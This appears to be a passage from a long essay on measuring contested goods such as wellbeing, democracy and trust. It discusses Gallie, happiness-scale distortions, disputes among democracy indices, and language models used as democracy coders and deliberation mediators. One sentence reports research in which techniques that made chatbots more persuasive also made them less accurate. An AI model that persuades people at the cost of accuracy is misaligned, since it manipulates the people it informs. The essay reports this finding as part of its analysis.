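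A *vague* word has unclear limits. People may disagree about whether a man of 178 centimetres is tall, but they agree on which of two men is taller, so vagueness doesn't stop anyone from measuring height. Contestedness is worse for measurement because people disagree about which of two cases has more of the good. Gallie accepts that contested concepts are also somewhat ambiguous and vague, but pointing out the different uses doesn't end the argument, because each side still thinks its own use is right.

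### Confusion and relativism

Gallie sets two further conditions meant to separate contested concepts from confused ones. Without them, a critic could say that a team trying to bowl fast and a team trying to bowl straight are playing different games and have nothing to argue about. First, all sides must trace their use of the concept back to an original model whose authority they accept, just as every team in his story learned from the same great players. Second, it must be plausible that rivalry between the sides develops the original achievement as well as possible. The fast bowlers might never have become so good if they hadn't needed to win supporters from the straight bowlers.

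The shared model helps because it gives the teams a common subject. The benefits of rivalry show at most that the argument is useful, and Gallie admits that the argument could instead frustrate the activity or divide society. Neither condition applies neatly to measurement, since people have no single agreed model of a good life. The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a more practical test for verbal disputes in general, which is to stop using the disputed word. For example, two ministers might disagree about whether national wellbeing has risen. An official asks them to drop the word and tells them that people are more satisfied with their lives but in a worse mood from day to day. If the ministers now agree on what to do, they were merely confused, but if they still disagree about which of the two the budget should improve, their dispute is about values.

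The other main objection is that Gallie's view leads to relativism. If no general principle can decide between rival uses, one answer may be as good as another. Gallie replies by describing a man who half-heartedly supports one of the teams. A superb performance by the fast bowlers reminds him of something he had always admired in the original players, and he changes sides. Committed supporters of other teams don't switch, but they admit that the performance counts in the fast bowlers' favour. People can therefore recognise the force of an argument that doesn't convert them, and some changes of mind are more reasonable than others.

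This is a good answer to the claim that anything goes, but not to a milder relativism. Whether the performance should convert someone depends on what he already valued, and Gallie grants that some differences in people's basic attitudes have no logical justification. Even the milder version is a problem for a statistical office, which has to publish a figure this year for people who start from different values.

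### Why there may be no neutral measure

The difficulty for measurement can be put as a short argument:

1. To measure a good, people need a rule for what counts as more of it.
2. For some goods, every such rule favours one party to a dispute about values.
3. Those goods therefore have no neutral measure.

A statistical office might try to avoid the first premise by publishing twelve separate figures. If all twelve rise, it can report progress without saying which matters most. But if six rise and six fall, it can't say whether things have improved, and a government with a limited budget still has to choose between them. Someone also has to decide which twelve figures to publish. The first premise is therefore true of any measure that must rank every pair of cases, though people can make some comparisons without such a measure.

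The second premise is weaker than it looks, because rival rules often agree. A civil war makes people miserable, frustrates their plans and ruins their health, so it lowers wellbeing by almost any rule. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova gives the example of child wellbeing measures in *Can the science of well-being be objective?* At their best, these measures record conditions that help children grow up happier, healthier and closer to other people, outcomes that all the major theories current in the West regard as good.

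Better evidence can also bring the rules closer together. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans with higher incomes rated their lives more highly, but that emotional wellbeing did not improve with income above about $75,000 a year. Alexandrova cites this as a case where the choice of measure radically changes the verdict on economic growth. In 2023, however, Kahneman and two colleagues concluded that happiness keeps rising with income for most people and levels off only among the least happy. The earlier questionnaire could not distinguish well between people who were fairly happy and those who were happier still, so the apparent choice between values was largely the result of a flawed measure.

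The argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that, for a contested good, no rule can rank every pair of cases without taking sides, though many pairs can be ranked without doing so.

### Two lives and three theories

Wellbeing is a good test case because philosophers have worked out rival accounts of it in detail. *Hedonism* holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. *Desire-satisfaction* theories hold that it goes well to the extent that people get what they want, or would want if they were well informed. *Objective-list* theories hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and health, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

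Clara is a painter who is anxious most days, has few friends and is often ill. But she paints well, which she has wanted to do since she was a child, and she wouldn't swap her life for another. Daniel enjoys most of his days, has many friends and is rarely ill. But he wanted above all to compose music and raise children. He did neither and still wishes he had. Daniel's life is better according to hedonism, and Clara's is better according to desire-satisfaction theories, although nobody disputes any fact about either of them.

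An objective list can support either ranking. Suppose the list has three items, and everyone agrees on these scores out of 10:

| | Achievement | Friendship | Health | Equal weights | 70 per cent on achievement, 15 on each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 9 | 2 | 3 | 4.7 | 7.05 |
| Daniel | 3 | 8 | 8 | 6.3 | 4.5 |

Two people can accept the same theory of well-being, the same list of its components and the same scores on each, and still disagree about who has the better life because they weight the components differently. This is a numerical version of Gallie's third condition, that people can rank the parts of a good in different orders of importance.

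The choice of measure also limits what researchers can discover. Alexandrova points out that psychologists who measure only people's moods could never find that a tortured artist is doing well, however firmly she endorses her life. Psychologists who rely on life-satisfaction questionnaires could never reach that conclusion about a constant complainer.

### Can a science of wellbeing be objective?

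Researchers have found that long commutes are associated with lower wellbeing. Alexandrova calls this a *mixed claim*, meaning an empirical claim about a cause or a correlation that contains at least one term whose definition presupposes a value judgement.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought in 1961 that scientists could keep such judgements out of their work by making only conditional claims, such as that long commutes lower wellbeing *if* wellbeing is life satisfaction. Alexandrova replies that somebody must still decide which definitions to study. Scientists can't adopt the community's view, because its members disagree. They can't test every view either, because some traditions identify wellbeing with knowledge of God or with a meditative state. Leaving the choice to philosophers wouldn't be enough, because value judgements come up throughout the research, for example when scientists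 decide which kinds of parental involvement are healthy. Scientists also learn about values from facts. Developmental psychologists regard attachment as crucial to a child's wellbeing because they know what growing up in institutions does to orphans.

Alexandrova sees two main dangers in mixed claims. Scientists may impose a definition that the people they study have good reason to reject, or they may not notice that they have made a value judgement at all. She proposes three rules:

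1. State the values that a measure presupposes.
2. Check whether the finding holds under rival definitions.
3. If it doesn't, choose the definition through public deliberation that includes researchers, officials and the people affected.

Her example is an inquiry that Britain's Office for National Statistics held between 2010 and 2012. The office published possible measures of national wellbeing and asked the public what was missing. The final set of measures combined happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of meaning with objective indicators such as life expectancy.

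Objectivity in this sense is a property of the procedure. It gives people a reason to trust the science but doesn't prove that the chosen definition is correct. Alexandrova is also closer to Nagel than she suggests, because a scientist who writes "we assume that wellbeing consists in life satisfaction" has more or less made a conditional claim. She adds a way to choose the assumption, which is better than letting researchers pick whichever measure is easiest to use. But the British solution of including as many items as practical only postpones the dispute until the items move in opposite directions.

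### What a 7 out of 10 means

People who agree that wellbeing is happiness still have to interpret survey answers. A common question asks whether people are "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy". Researchers often code the answers as 0, 1 and 2 and take an average, which treats the two steps as equal. But the answers only come in an order, and nothing in them fixes the size of the steps:

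| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average with labels 0, 1, 2 | Average with labels 0, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northtown | 10% | 80% | 10% | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Southtown | 30% | 45% | 25% | 0.95 | 1.20 |

The choice of labels determines whether Northtown or Southtown ranks as happier, because Southtown has more people at both ends of the scale.

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, prove that survey answers can establish which of two groups is happier on average only under very strict conditions, because people who give the same answer may not be equally happy. One condition is that nobody in the happier group gives the lowest answer and nobody in the other group gives the highest.

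Researchers can instead assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group, with mean μ and variance σ². Bond and Lang then stretch the scale by replacing each person's happiness h with e<sup>ch</sup>. Everyone stays in the same order, but the gaps at the top widen. The group's average becomes exp(cμ + c²σ²/2), so a group with a larger variance gains more from the stretch. If Northtown has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and Southtown has 0.9 and 1.2, their averages are equal at c = 1 and Southtown's is higher at any larger c. When the happier group has the larger variance, stretching the bottom of the scale can reverse the ranking. The ranking holds under every such stretch only if the variances are exactly equal, which no sample can establish.

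Bond and Lang's empirical appendix, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (2018), applies the method to nine well-known findings and reverses them all. One is the Easterlin paradox, that Americans have become much richer without becoming happier on average. Because their answers also became less spread out as incomes rose, average happiness went up if the gaps at the unhappy end of the scale are large enough. The trend turns upward at about c = −0.68 (a negative c stretches the bottom of the scale), but the rise becomes statistically significant at the 5 per cent level only at c = −2.25, a far stronger distortion.

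One reply is to compare medians instead of averages. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) argues that a ranking of medians is stable because the person in the middle stays in the middle under any relabelling. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) adds that many published results still hold if researchers read them as statements about medians. But a programme that helps only the most miserable tenth of the population leaves the median unchanged, and many people would consider that kind of programme the most important.

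The economist Caspar Kaiser and his co-authors accept that reversals are possible and ask how much distortion they require. Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik found that, roughly, relabelling can't reverse a ranking if one group has a larger share of people above every possible cut-off on the scale. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) measures distortion from 0, when all the steps on a scale are equal, to 1, when a single step covers the whole scale. In the example above, the towns are tied once the upper step is a third larger than the lower one, which is a distortion of only 0.14.

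To find out how much distortion is realistic, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked people in Britain and the United States to use sliders to show how far apart they considered the answers on an 11-point life-satisfaction scale. Among the 883 who passed the checks, the average distortion was 0.174. The researchers call this mild, though sliders in random positions would average only about 0.3. They also reproduced 73 published papers on wellbeing, containing more than 28,000 estimates. About 25 per cent of the results can change sign under a plausible relabelling of the scale, and about 60 per cent can if any relabelling is allowed. Of the estimates originally significant at the 0.1 per cent level, about 95 per cent stayed significant at the 5 per cent level however the researchers relabelled the scale.

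The relative size of two effects is much less certain than their direction. Unemployment almost certainly makes people less satisfied, and higher income almost certainly makes them more satisfied, but the estimated income needed to make up for losing a job varies substantially with the assumed distances between points on the satisfaction scale. A government needs that kind of comparison to choose between two programmes.

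The spacing between points on the scale is partly a question of psychology, which further experiments could narrow down, and partly a question of values. Someone may believe that every step feels the same and still think that raising a person from 2 to 3 matters more than raising another from 8 to 9, because the first person is worse off. In the calculation, that judgement has the same effect as relabelling the scale.

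All this assumes that people use the scale in the same way. Bond and Lang rejected that assumption in every case where the data let them test it. When a question had only three possible answers, they couldn't test it, because men who are happier than women look the same in the data as men who have lower standards for calling themselves happy.

People can also change their own standards over time. A woman might rate her life 7 in 2010 and 7 again in 2020, but say in 2020 that her life ten years earlier was really a 5. If her memory is right, her life has improved by 2 points and she now expects more of a 7. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) notes that Kaiser has used such memories to study how people's use of the scale changes. The economists Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik applied a similar idea to old American surveys. After correcting for these changes,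 they estimate that Americans' wellbeing rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, which would remove the Easterlin paradox without stretching the scale. But the correction depends on memory, and they had earlier found that happy people tend to exaggerate how much their lives have improved.

### Finding agreement, producing it and being right

AI could make Alexandrova's second rule much easier to follow. A system could repeat an analysis under fifty definitions of wellbeing and hundreds of ways of spacing the points on the scale, then list the conclusions that hold under all of them. People would then need to argue only about the conclusions that change with the definition or the spacing.

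For those, Alexandrova recommends deliberation, which she admits is "expensive, difficult to realize and uncertain". In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published an experiment that suggested a cheaper way, using a system they named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted several joint statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the group saw the draft with the best predicted support. Members then criticised it and the system revised it. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The language model was far weaker than those available today, so we can infer little from the experiment about how well a current system would do.

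A related approach, *generative social choice*, uses a language model to help write a short list of statements instead of a single one. The statements are chosen so that each sizeable group of participants has one that represents it. In 2025 Niclas Boehmer, Sara Fish and Ariel Procaccia extended the method to limit the total length of the list, and tried it on opinions about improving a city and on drug reviews. For a contested good, such a list may be more informative than a compromise, because readers can see where people still disagree.

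When a group does endorse one statement, the machine may have found an agreement that already existed. For example, one resident may talk about dignity and another about independence, when both want old people to be able to stay in their own homes. The machine may also have produced the agreement by changing people's minds. That can be reasonable, as it was for Gallie's half-hearted supporter. But in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate.

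The number of people who sign a statement doesn't show whether the mediator produced their agreement or they already had something in common. To find out, researchers could give similar groups mediators with different instructions, and record everyone's views in private before and after the discussion. If one mediator leads its groups to define wellbeing as pleasure and another leads its groups to define it as achievement, the mediators are producing the agreement. If the groups reach much the same statement with either mediator, it is more likely that they had something in common to begin with.

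Agreement of either kind can be mistaken. People who have grown used to having little may accept a definition of wellbeing that requires little, and a convinced hedonist has no reason to think hedonism false because she lost a vote. The vote does give a statistical office some authority to use the winning definition. If the office also publishes the figures for pleasure and suffering, the hedonist can still judge how the country is doing by her own standard.

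## Institutional health and the disagreement among democracy indices

Democracy indices are the most developed attempt to measure institutional health. Several organisations score nearly every country on how freely its people can choose and criticise their government. Democracy was one of Gallie's examples of a contested concept, so these scores also show how much careful measurement can achieve when people disagree about what the good is.

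Four indices are in wide use:

- *Freedom House*, an American organisation, asks 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties. Its analysts and advisers agree on 0 to 4 points for each, and the points add up to a total out of 100.
- *Polity*, a research project, has a small team code how a country chooses its leader, what limits the leader's power and how openly people can compete for office. Scores run from −10 to 10, and 6 or more usually counts as a democracy.
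- The *Economist Intelligence Unit* (EIU), a sister company of the magazine, has analysts answer 60 questions, partly from opinion surveys. It averages the answers within five categories, including political participation and political culture, and then averages the categories.
- *V-Dem*, short for Varieties of Democracy, has its headquarters at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. According to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), it draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts and measures over 600 attributes of democracy.

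### From experts' answers to a score

V-Dem asks experts narrow questions, such as whether a particular national election was free and fair. They answer that question on a scale from 0, for an election whose official result had little to do with what people wanted, to 4, for one with only minor and mostly unintentional faults. Typically five to ten experts rate each country, and they often disagree. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) reports that the standard deviation among experts answering the same question is usually 20 to 25 per cent of the scale, or almost a full point on the election scale.

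Some of these disagreements are about what happened, and others are about how bad an election must be to get a 2. V-Dem uses a statistical model to separate them. In the model, each expert perceives the election's true quality, z, with some error, e, and compares what she perceives, z + e, with her own cut-offs. She gives a score of k when z + e lies between her cut-offs for k and k + 1.

Two experts can both correctly perceive an election's quality as 0.6 on the underlying scale and still rate it differently. A lenient expert who gives a 3 to anything above 0.5 will rate it 3, while a strict one who gives a 3 only above 0.7 will rate it 2. If the strict expert also marks other elections lower than her colleagues do, the model attributes the low mark to her cut-offs and not to the election. It also gives less weight to experts whose ratings tend to move opposite to everyone else's.

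The model assumes that an expert's cut-offs stay the same from year to year. If all the experts became stricter at the same time, the scores would fall even if the countries they rate had not changed.

### Averaging or multiplying

V-Dem then combines the answers. Its electoral democracy index has five components. Two are largely factual: how many citizens have the right to vote, and whether voters choose their officials. The other three, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression, come from the experts' ratings.

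Suppose a simpler index has two components, elections and press freedom, and a country scores 0.9 on the first and 0.4 on the second. Averaging the scores gives 0.65, but multiplying them gives 0.36. Averaging allows good elections to make up for a censored press, while multiplying treats both as necessary, so a country with perfect elections and no free press would score 0.

The choice between averaging and multiplying the components can reverse a ranking. A neighbour that scores 0.62 on both components ranks below the first country by the average (0.62) but above it by the product (0.38). The choice also affects how fast democracy seems to decline. If the first country's press score falls from 0.4 to 0.3, its average drops by 8 per cent and its product by 25 per cent.

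V-Dem's electoral index averages an additive and a multiplicative version, which gives about 0.51 in this example. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, a group that includes V-Dem's director, argue in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that the rule for combining scores should follow from the definition of democracy. They repeat an older criticism that Freedom House combines its scores by simple rules that it doesn't justify. But an observer who knew everything about a country's elections and newspapers couldn't tell from those facts whether to average or multiply, because she would first have to decide whether strength in one can compensate for weakness in the other.

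### Has the world become less democratic?

*Democratic backsliding* is the weakening, by those in power, of the institutions that sustain democracy. The average V-Dem and Freedom House scores fell modestly in the decade to 2021. Little and Meng wanted to know whether the fall would also appear in facts that take little judgement to record, so they collected such indicators for the period from 1980 to about 2020:

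- Governing parties lost elections about as often in recent years as around 2000.
- The winners' average share of votes and seats had, if anything, gone down.
- An index of whether several parties could compete rose from around 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s and then stayed level.
- Between 2000 and 2018, leaders came up against a term limit 234 times. They seriously tried to evade it 60 times and succeeded 34 times, with no clear trend.
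- The number of journalists in jail had risen since about 2000, but the number murdered had fallen since about 2008.

Little and Meng averaged 12 indicators of this kind into a single index, which in 2020 was close to its highest level ever. When they weighted countries by population, the index began to fall around 2018, but that result depended heavily on India and China.

They offer two explanations for why the experts' scores fell and the simpler indicators did not. One is that news coverage of backsliding has increased, which may have made experts everywhere more pessimistic. The change in the average score would then be the real change plus the change in the experts' shared bias, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much is due to each. The other is that leaders have switched to subtler methods of weakening democracy, which experts notice but simple indicators don't capture.

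Little and Meng think that bias explains at least part of the difference. They argue that if incumbents had become better at subtle manipulation, their win rate should have risen, and it has not. But this assumes that incumbents would lose no more often than before if there were no manipulation. Suppose voters have become harder to please, so that fair elections would now remove 60 governments in 100 instead of 50. If manipulation saves ten of them, governments still lose half the time, although democracy has got worse. Little and Meng acknowledge this possibility but know of no evidence for it.

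### The reply from V-Dem

Knutsen and colleagues looked in V-Dem's own data for signs that its experts had grown more pessimistic. General pessimism should lower scores nearly everywhere, but between 2012 and 2022 the electoral index fell clearly in 32 countries, rose clearly in 11 and did not change clearly in more than 100. In the declining countries, ratings of free expression were among those that fell most often, and ratings of matters such as vote buying were among those that fell least often. Experts may also revise their old ratings when they submit new ones. Since 2019, fewer than 1.4 per cent had done so on any of the index's variables, and those who did were not systematically more negative.

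These results are evidence against a uniform bias, but not against one that affects only countries in the news or only the vaguest questions. Experts may also leave old ratings unchanged because revising them is tedious.

The group's criticism of Little and Meng's index is stronger. In 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, China got the maximum score of 1.00 on it, compared with 0.10 on V-Dem's electoral index and 0.15 on a rescaled version of Polity. China had data for only four of the 12 indicators and passed all four, partly because its 1982 constitution contained term limits. Turkey got its highest score, 0.95, in 1980, when its army seized power. Little and Meng had warned that their index was not meant for judging single countries. But missing data also distort the world average, because countries whose V-Dem scores were falling were more likely to lack data on the simple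 indicators.

Simple indicators involve judgement too. When two people independently coded the same elections for one of the databases that Little and Meng used, they agreed 83 per cent of the time on average.

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested for this bias in an experiment with 334 of V-Dem's experts, 88 per cent of whom believed that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. The researchers asked a random half about the world first and then about the country each expert knew best, and asked the others in the reverse order. On a scale from 0 (a substantial decline) to 1 (a substantial improvement), experts asked about the world first rated the trend in their own country's democracy at 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They did, however, rate their country's restaurants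 lower than the others did, at 0.63 compared with 0.71.

This is reassuring, but one survey question is a weak substitute for ten years of headlines, and most of the experts were already pessimistic at the start. Several of the researchers also work on V-Dem, although Little and Meng commented on the design.

Experts can also become more optimistic. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound* reports on a series of surveys that ask experts to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The average rating fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025, then recovered to 60 by July 2026.

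Together, the tests make it unlikely that pessimism alone explains the decline. They can't rule out that pessimism exaggerates the decline somewhat, and the unweighted decline was already small.

### What formal indicators miss

Freedom House replied to Little and Meng in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, which attributes the disagreement to the range of indicators each side uses. Elections are easier to count than the pressures that shape them. A government can buy television stations through friendly businessmen, send tax inspectors to critical newspapers and fill the courts with loyal judges without cancelling an election or banning a party.

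Many formal indicators also have a low pass mark. One indicator in Little and Meng's index gives a legislature the top score for competitiveness if several parties won seats and the largest has less than 75 per cent of them. A ruling party could raise its share from 45 to 74 per cent by intimidating its rivals, and the legislature would keep its top score. An institution measured this way looks healthy until it falls below the mark, as do other goods that decline unseen.

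The same rule can mean opposite things in different countries. Knutsen and colleagues note that Rafael Correa abolished term limits in Ecuador so he could run again, whereas Recep Tayyip Erdoğan adopted them in Turkey while concentrating power in his own hands. An indicator that records only whether term limits exist would count Erdoğan's change as progress.

Precise rules are also easier to game, because a government can learn exactly what it has to do to pass. Researchers once looked for election fraud in the digits of official results, since people who invent numbers tend to favour some digits over others. After the method became public, officials could defeat it by choosing digits at random. A government would find it harder to win the approval of a group of independent experts, although it can still hide things from them.

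If autocrats increasingly avoid whatever is easy to document, formal indicators will miss more of what they do each year. This bias changes over time, like the one Little and Meng suspect in the experts, but it makes the world look more democratic than it is.

### The 2026 report and the case of India

V-Dem's latest report is much gloomier than the figures that started the dispute. Its executive summary, reposted in beSpacific's *Democracy Report 2026*, counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, and 74 per cent of the world's people live in the autocracies. The United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. WEXFO's *V-Dem 2026 freedom of expression under historic pressure* (2026) reports that freedom of expression deteriorated more than any other right, declining in 44 countries. It is also one of the hardest rights to measure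 with formal indicators.

The world has almost as many democracies as autocracies, so the figure of 74 per cent of people living under autocracy depends on a few very large countries. V-Dem classifies India as an electoral autocracy, meaning a country whose multiparty elections fall short of democratic standards. India has about 18 per cent of the world's people. If it counted as a democracy, the share living under autocracy would be about 56 per cent.

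Other indices do count India as at least partly democratic. Freedom House called it "partly free" in its 2025 edition, and the EIU called it a "flawed democracy" in its index for 2024. The disagreement may come partly from how indices combine their component scores. In Freedom House's 2024 edition, India received 33 of 40 points for political rights but only 33 of 60 for civil liberties. As fractions these are 0.83 and 0.55, which average 0.69 but multiply to 0.45. To count as a democracy under V-Dem's rules, a country must score above 0.5 on its electoral index, among other conditions. If the same threshold were applied to Freedom House's ratings, India would pass if they were averaged but fail if they were multiplied.

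The rule can't be the whole explanation, however, because halfway between 0.69 and 0.45 is 0.57, which would still pass. V-Dem must therefore also differ from Freedom House in what it includes or in how harshly its experts judge India. The EIU defines democracy differently, giving political participation the same weight as civil liberties, so high turnout can offset pressure on journalists.

The United States is a clearer case of disagreement over coding. Little and Meng describe how Polity lowered the American score from 10 to 8 after Donald Trump's election in 2016, to 7 in 2019 and to 5 in 2020. The score of 5 put the country below the usual threshold for democracy and level with Somalia and Haiti, while V-Dem still classified it as a liberal democracy. Even the score of 8 was lower than Polity's score for the United States before women could vote, which suggests that its coders did not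 apply the same standard to both periods.

Many of these disagreements are practical difficulties that more evidence could settle. Researchers can fill in missing data and check disputed facts. They can test for drifting standards by asking today's experts to rate anonymous descriptions of elections from the 1990s. They can also apply one index's rule to another's ratings, as in the Indian example, to see how much of a disagreement comes from the ratings.

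No amount of evidence would settle other disagreements, because people have to decide whether democracy includes a free press or only competitive elections, whether one can make up for the other, and whether a world average should count countries or people. Researchers cannot avoid these choices, which mostly arise when they select and combine the ratings. Knutsen and colleagues cite a study of V-Dem's corruption ratings, which found that experts who favour free markets were no more likely than others to rate free-market economies as clean. This suggests that people with different politics can give similar answers when the question is narrow enough.

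V-Dem responds by publishing five overall indices, each based on a different idea of democracy, so readers can choose a definition. It also publishes the ratings of individual experts.

### Language models as democracy coders

Experts are expensive, so several teams have tried using language models instead. In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025), Weidmann, Faulborn and García asked two models V-Dem's questions about 53 indicators in 171 countries. The models received only the country's name, the year, the question and the possible answers. This cost less than €150, whereas human coders would probably have cost tens of thousands of euros.

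The average correlation between the models' ratings and V-Dem's scores was 0.64 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.50 for Meta's Llama-3.1. GPT-4o rated roughly 80 per cent of the countries lower than the experts did, while Llama rated 97 per cent of them higher. Both models came close to the experts' ratings where the experts agreed and were furthest off where the experts disagreed, which is where a second opinion would help most.

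Newer models have not clearly done better. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe 2026) repeated the task with GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, and found a correlation of 0.63. The best result was 0.68, from JEV, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Neither is among the most capable models available, so a stronger one might do better. But unlike GPT-4o and Llama, the newer models were trained after V-Dem had published the scores, so some of their agreement with the experts may come from memorizing the scores.

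All the models did worse on scores that had changed since the previous year, which is a serious weakness in a tool for detecting backsliding. A coder who copied the previous year's scores would agree with the experts on every score that had stayed the same but miss every change.

The choice of model could also alter a study's conclusions. *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (2025) compared six models with an expert index and found that they generally rated press freedom too low, but tended to favour the countries they came from. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) found that switching models in a test based on United Nations votes changed the level of support by almost 60 percentage points.

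Weidmann and colleagues averaged the scores from two models, and the result differed from the experts' scores by only about 0.1 points. The models' errors offset each other because one happened to be pessimistic and the other optimistic. If most models err in the same direction, averaging their scores does not remove the bias.

Language models may well lean the same way as the experts, because they learn from much the same material. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the models' training data over-represents English-language, recent and Western sources, and that models tend to repeat the received view of disputed episodes. The training data also includes the news coverage that may have influenced the experts, and probably V-Dem's own reports. If a model also finds a decline, its finding is therefore not independent evidence.

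Models are more useful when they have texts to work from. Denney and DiGiuseppe also had GPT-6 Luna rate every sentence of 18 British party manifestos on economic policy, and its average scores correlated at 0.98 with expert judgements. A similar system could read court rulings, broadcasting licences and local newspapers in hundreds of languages, and record facts that are now too expensive to collect, such as how often courts rule against the government. To reduce drift in standards, researchers could use one version of a model to rate documents from 1995 and 2025 with the dates removed, so that the same cut-offs apply to both.

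The documents would still depend on the institutions under study. Where censorship works, local newspapers report fewer abuses, and a model that counts those reports could score the lower count as an improvement.

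## Trust and the survey questions that measure it

Researchers measure how far a country's people trust one another by asking them, because there are no experts who could rate it the way experts rate courts. Since 1972 the General Social Survey has asked Americans whether "most people can be trusted" or "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". Between 1972 and 1996 about 40 per cent chose the first answer. The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries nearly the same question.

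Researchers use the question to measure *generalized trust*, the belief that people one doesn't know will usually behave decently. Newton and Zmerli, in *Three forms of trust and their association*, distinguish it from trust in particular people, such as relatives and neighbours, and from political trust, which concerns institutions such as parliaments and courts. A woman may leave her keys with a neighbour but expect a stranger to cheat her, or trust strangers but not her government. *Trustworthiness* is a quality of the person being trusted. A borrower is trustworthy if he repays the loan, whether or not the lender expected him to.

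*Social capital* is a looser term. In *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us About Social Capital?*, Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues use it for the shared values, beliefs and expectations that discourage people from exploiting one another and help strangers cooperate. Others use it for social networks, and some would drop the term because the things it covers often don't occur together.

Economists have relied on this one question in a lot of research linking trust with faster growth, better courts and less corruption. But people may answer it differently because they picture different people or mean different things by trust. The two answers also aren't opposites, since someone can think that 95 per cent of people are honest and still lock the door because of the other 5 per cent.

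### Does the question predict what people do with money?

Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring Trust*, compared students' answers with their behaviour. They surveyed 258 Harvard undergraduates, and a few weeks later 196 of them took part in experiments that included a *trust game*, played in pairs:

1. One player, the sender, receives $15 and decides how much to pass to the other, the recipient.
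2. The experimenters double whatever she passes on.
3. The recipient decides how much to give back.

If the sender passes on all $15, the recipient gets $30. If he then returns $20, both are better off than if she had sent nothing, but if he keeps it all, she has nothing. Economists usually treat the amount sent as a measure of trust and the share returned as a measure of trustworthiness.

Senders who had said that most people can be trusted sent only 22 cents more than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But recipients who had given that answer returned a share about 11 percentage points larger than other recipients did. The question therefore seemed to measure trustworthiness rather than trust. Asking students directly how trustworthy they were revealed nothing useful. *Measuring trust* (Aksoy, Harwell and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with the same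 procedure and got the same results.

The finding about senders is weaker than it sounds, because 71 per cent of them sent the full $15 in the original experiment, which left little variation to explain, and the margin of error was about $2 either way. A more specific question also predicted the amount sent better. Students who disagreed with the statement that you can't trust strangers any more sent $2.21 more than those who agreed. But only two of the twelve attitude measures predicted the amount sent, and with that many measures, one or two may do so by chance.

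Sapienza, Toldra-Simats and Zingales argue in *Understanding Trust* that the amount sent is itself a poor measure of trust, because a sender may be generous or enjoy taking risks as well as expect to get her money back. They had business students at the University of Chicago play with $50, tripled whatever was sent, and asked each sender how much she expected back for every amount she could send. They used other games to measure the students' generosity and attitude to risk.

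All three motives affected how much students sent, but a sender's expectations made no detectable difference to amounts below $20. A sender who passes on $12.50 and gets nothing back still leaves both players with $37.50 each, so a small transfer may be a gift that requires no trust. Answers to the survey question were fairly weakly related to what students expected back from large transfers. If trust is a belief about how others will behave, the survey question measures it with a lot of noise, and the amount sent also reflects other motives.

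This also explains the puzzle at Harvard. People partly judge others by themselves, and in Chicago students' own behaviour as recipients was closely related to what they expected from other recipients. Honest students therefore tend to say that people can be trusted. Experiments with German and Dutch households, who differ from one another far more than students do, did not find a link between trusting answers and trustworthy behaviour. Sapienza and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that business students asked about "most people" may think of other business students, whom they can reasonably expect to resemble them.

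### Who are "most people"?

The same problem affects comparisons between countries. If Koreans think of their neighbours when they hear "most people" and Swedes think of strangers, the same answer means different things. *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?* (Delhey, Newton and Welzel) calls this the radius problem and uses data from 51 countries to estimate how wide a circle of people respondents have in mind.

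The World Values Survey also asks people how far they trust familiar groups, such as their neighbours, and unfamiliar ones, such as people of another nationality. If the people in a country who give the trusting answer to the standard question are mostly those who trust foreigners, they probably had strangers in mind. If they are mostly those who trust their neighbours, they were probably thinking of people they know.

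In 41 of the 51 countries, respondents took "most people" to mean mainly people outside their own circle, so the question worked roughly as intended. But respondents in some countries had a much narrower range of people in mind than those in others, and adjusting for this changes the rankings. South Korea drops 18 places and Thailand 17, according to Marginal Revolution's *How far does the radius of trust extend?* (2014). Welzel told Huggins (2011), in *Survey*, that people in these countries and in China trust those they know but not strangers.

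The adjustment uses a single radius for each country, so it can't correct one person's answer. If the radius is estimated only once, the adjustment also can't account for later changes in whom people mean by "most people." Villagers who move to a city, for example, may start to think of the strangers on the bus instead of the families next door. The trust score could then fall even if nobody had become less trusting of either group.

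### 17,303 lost wallets

In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues measured honesty without asking anyone about it. In 355 cities in 40 countries, their assistants went to the counter of a bank, hotel, museum, post office or public office, said they had found a wallet in the street, and left it with an employee. Each wallet was a transparent card case holding a shopping list, usually a key, and business cards with the owner's email address. Some held no money, and others held the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers counted how many employees wrote to the owner within 100 days.

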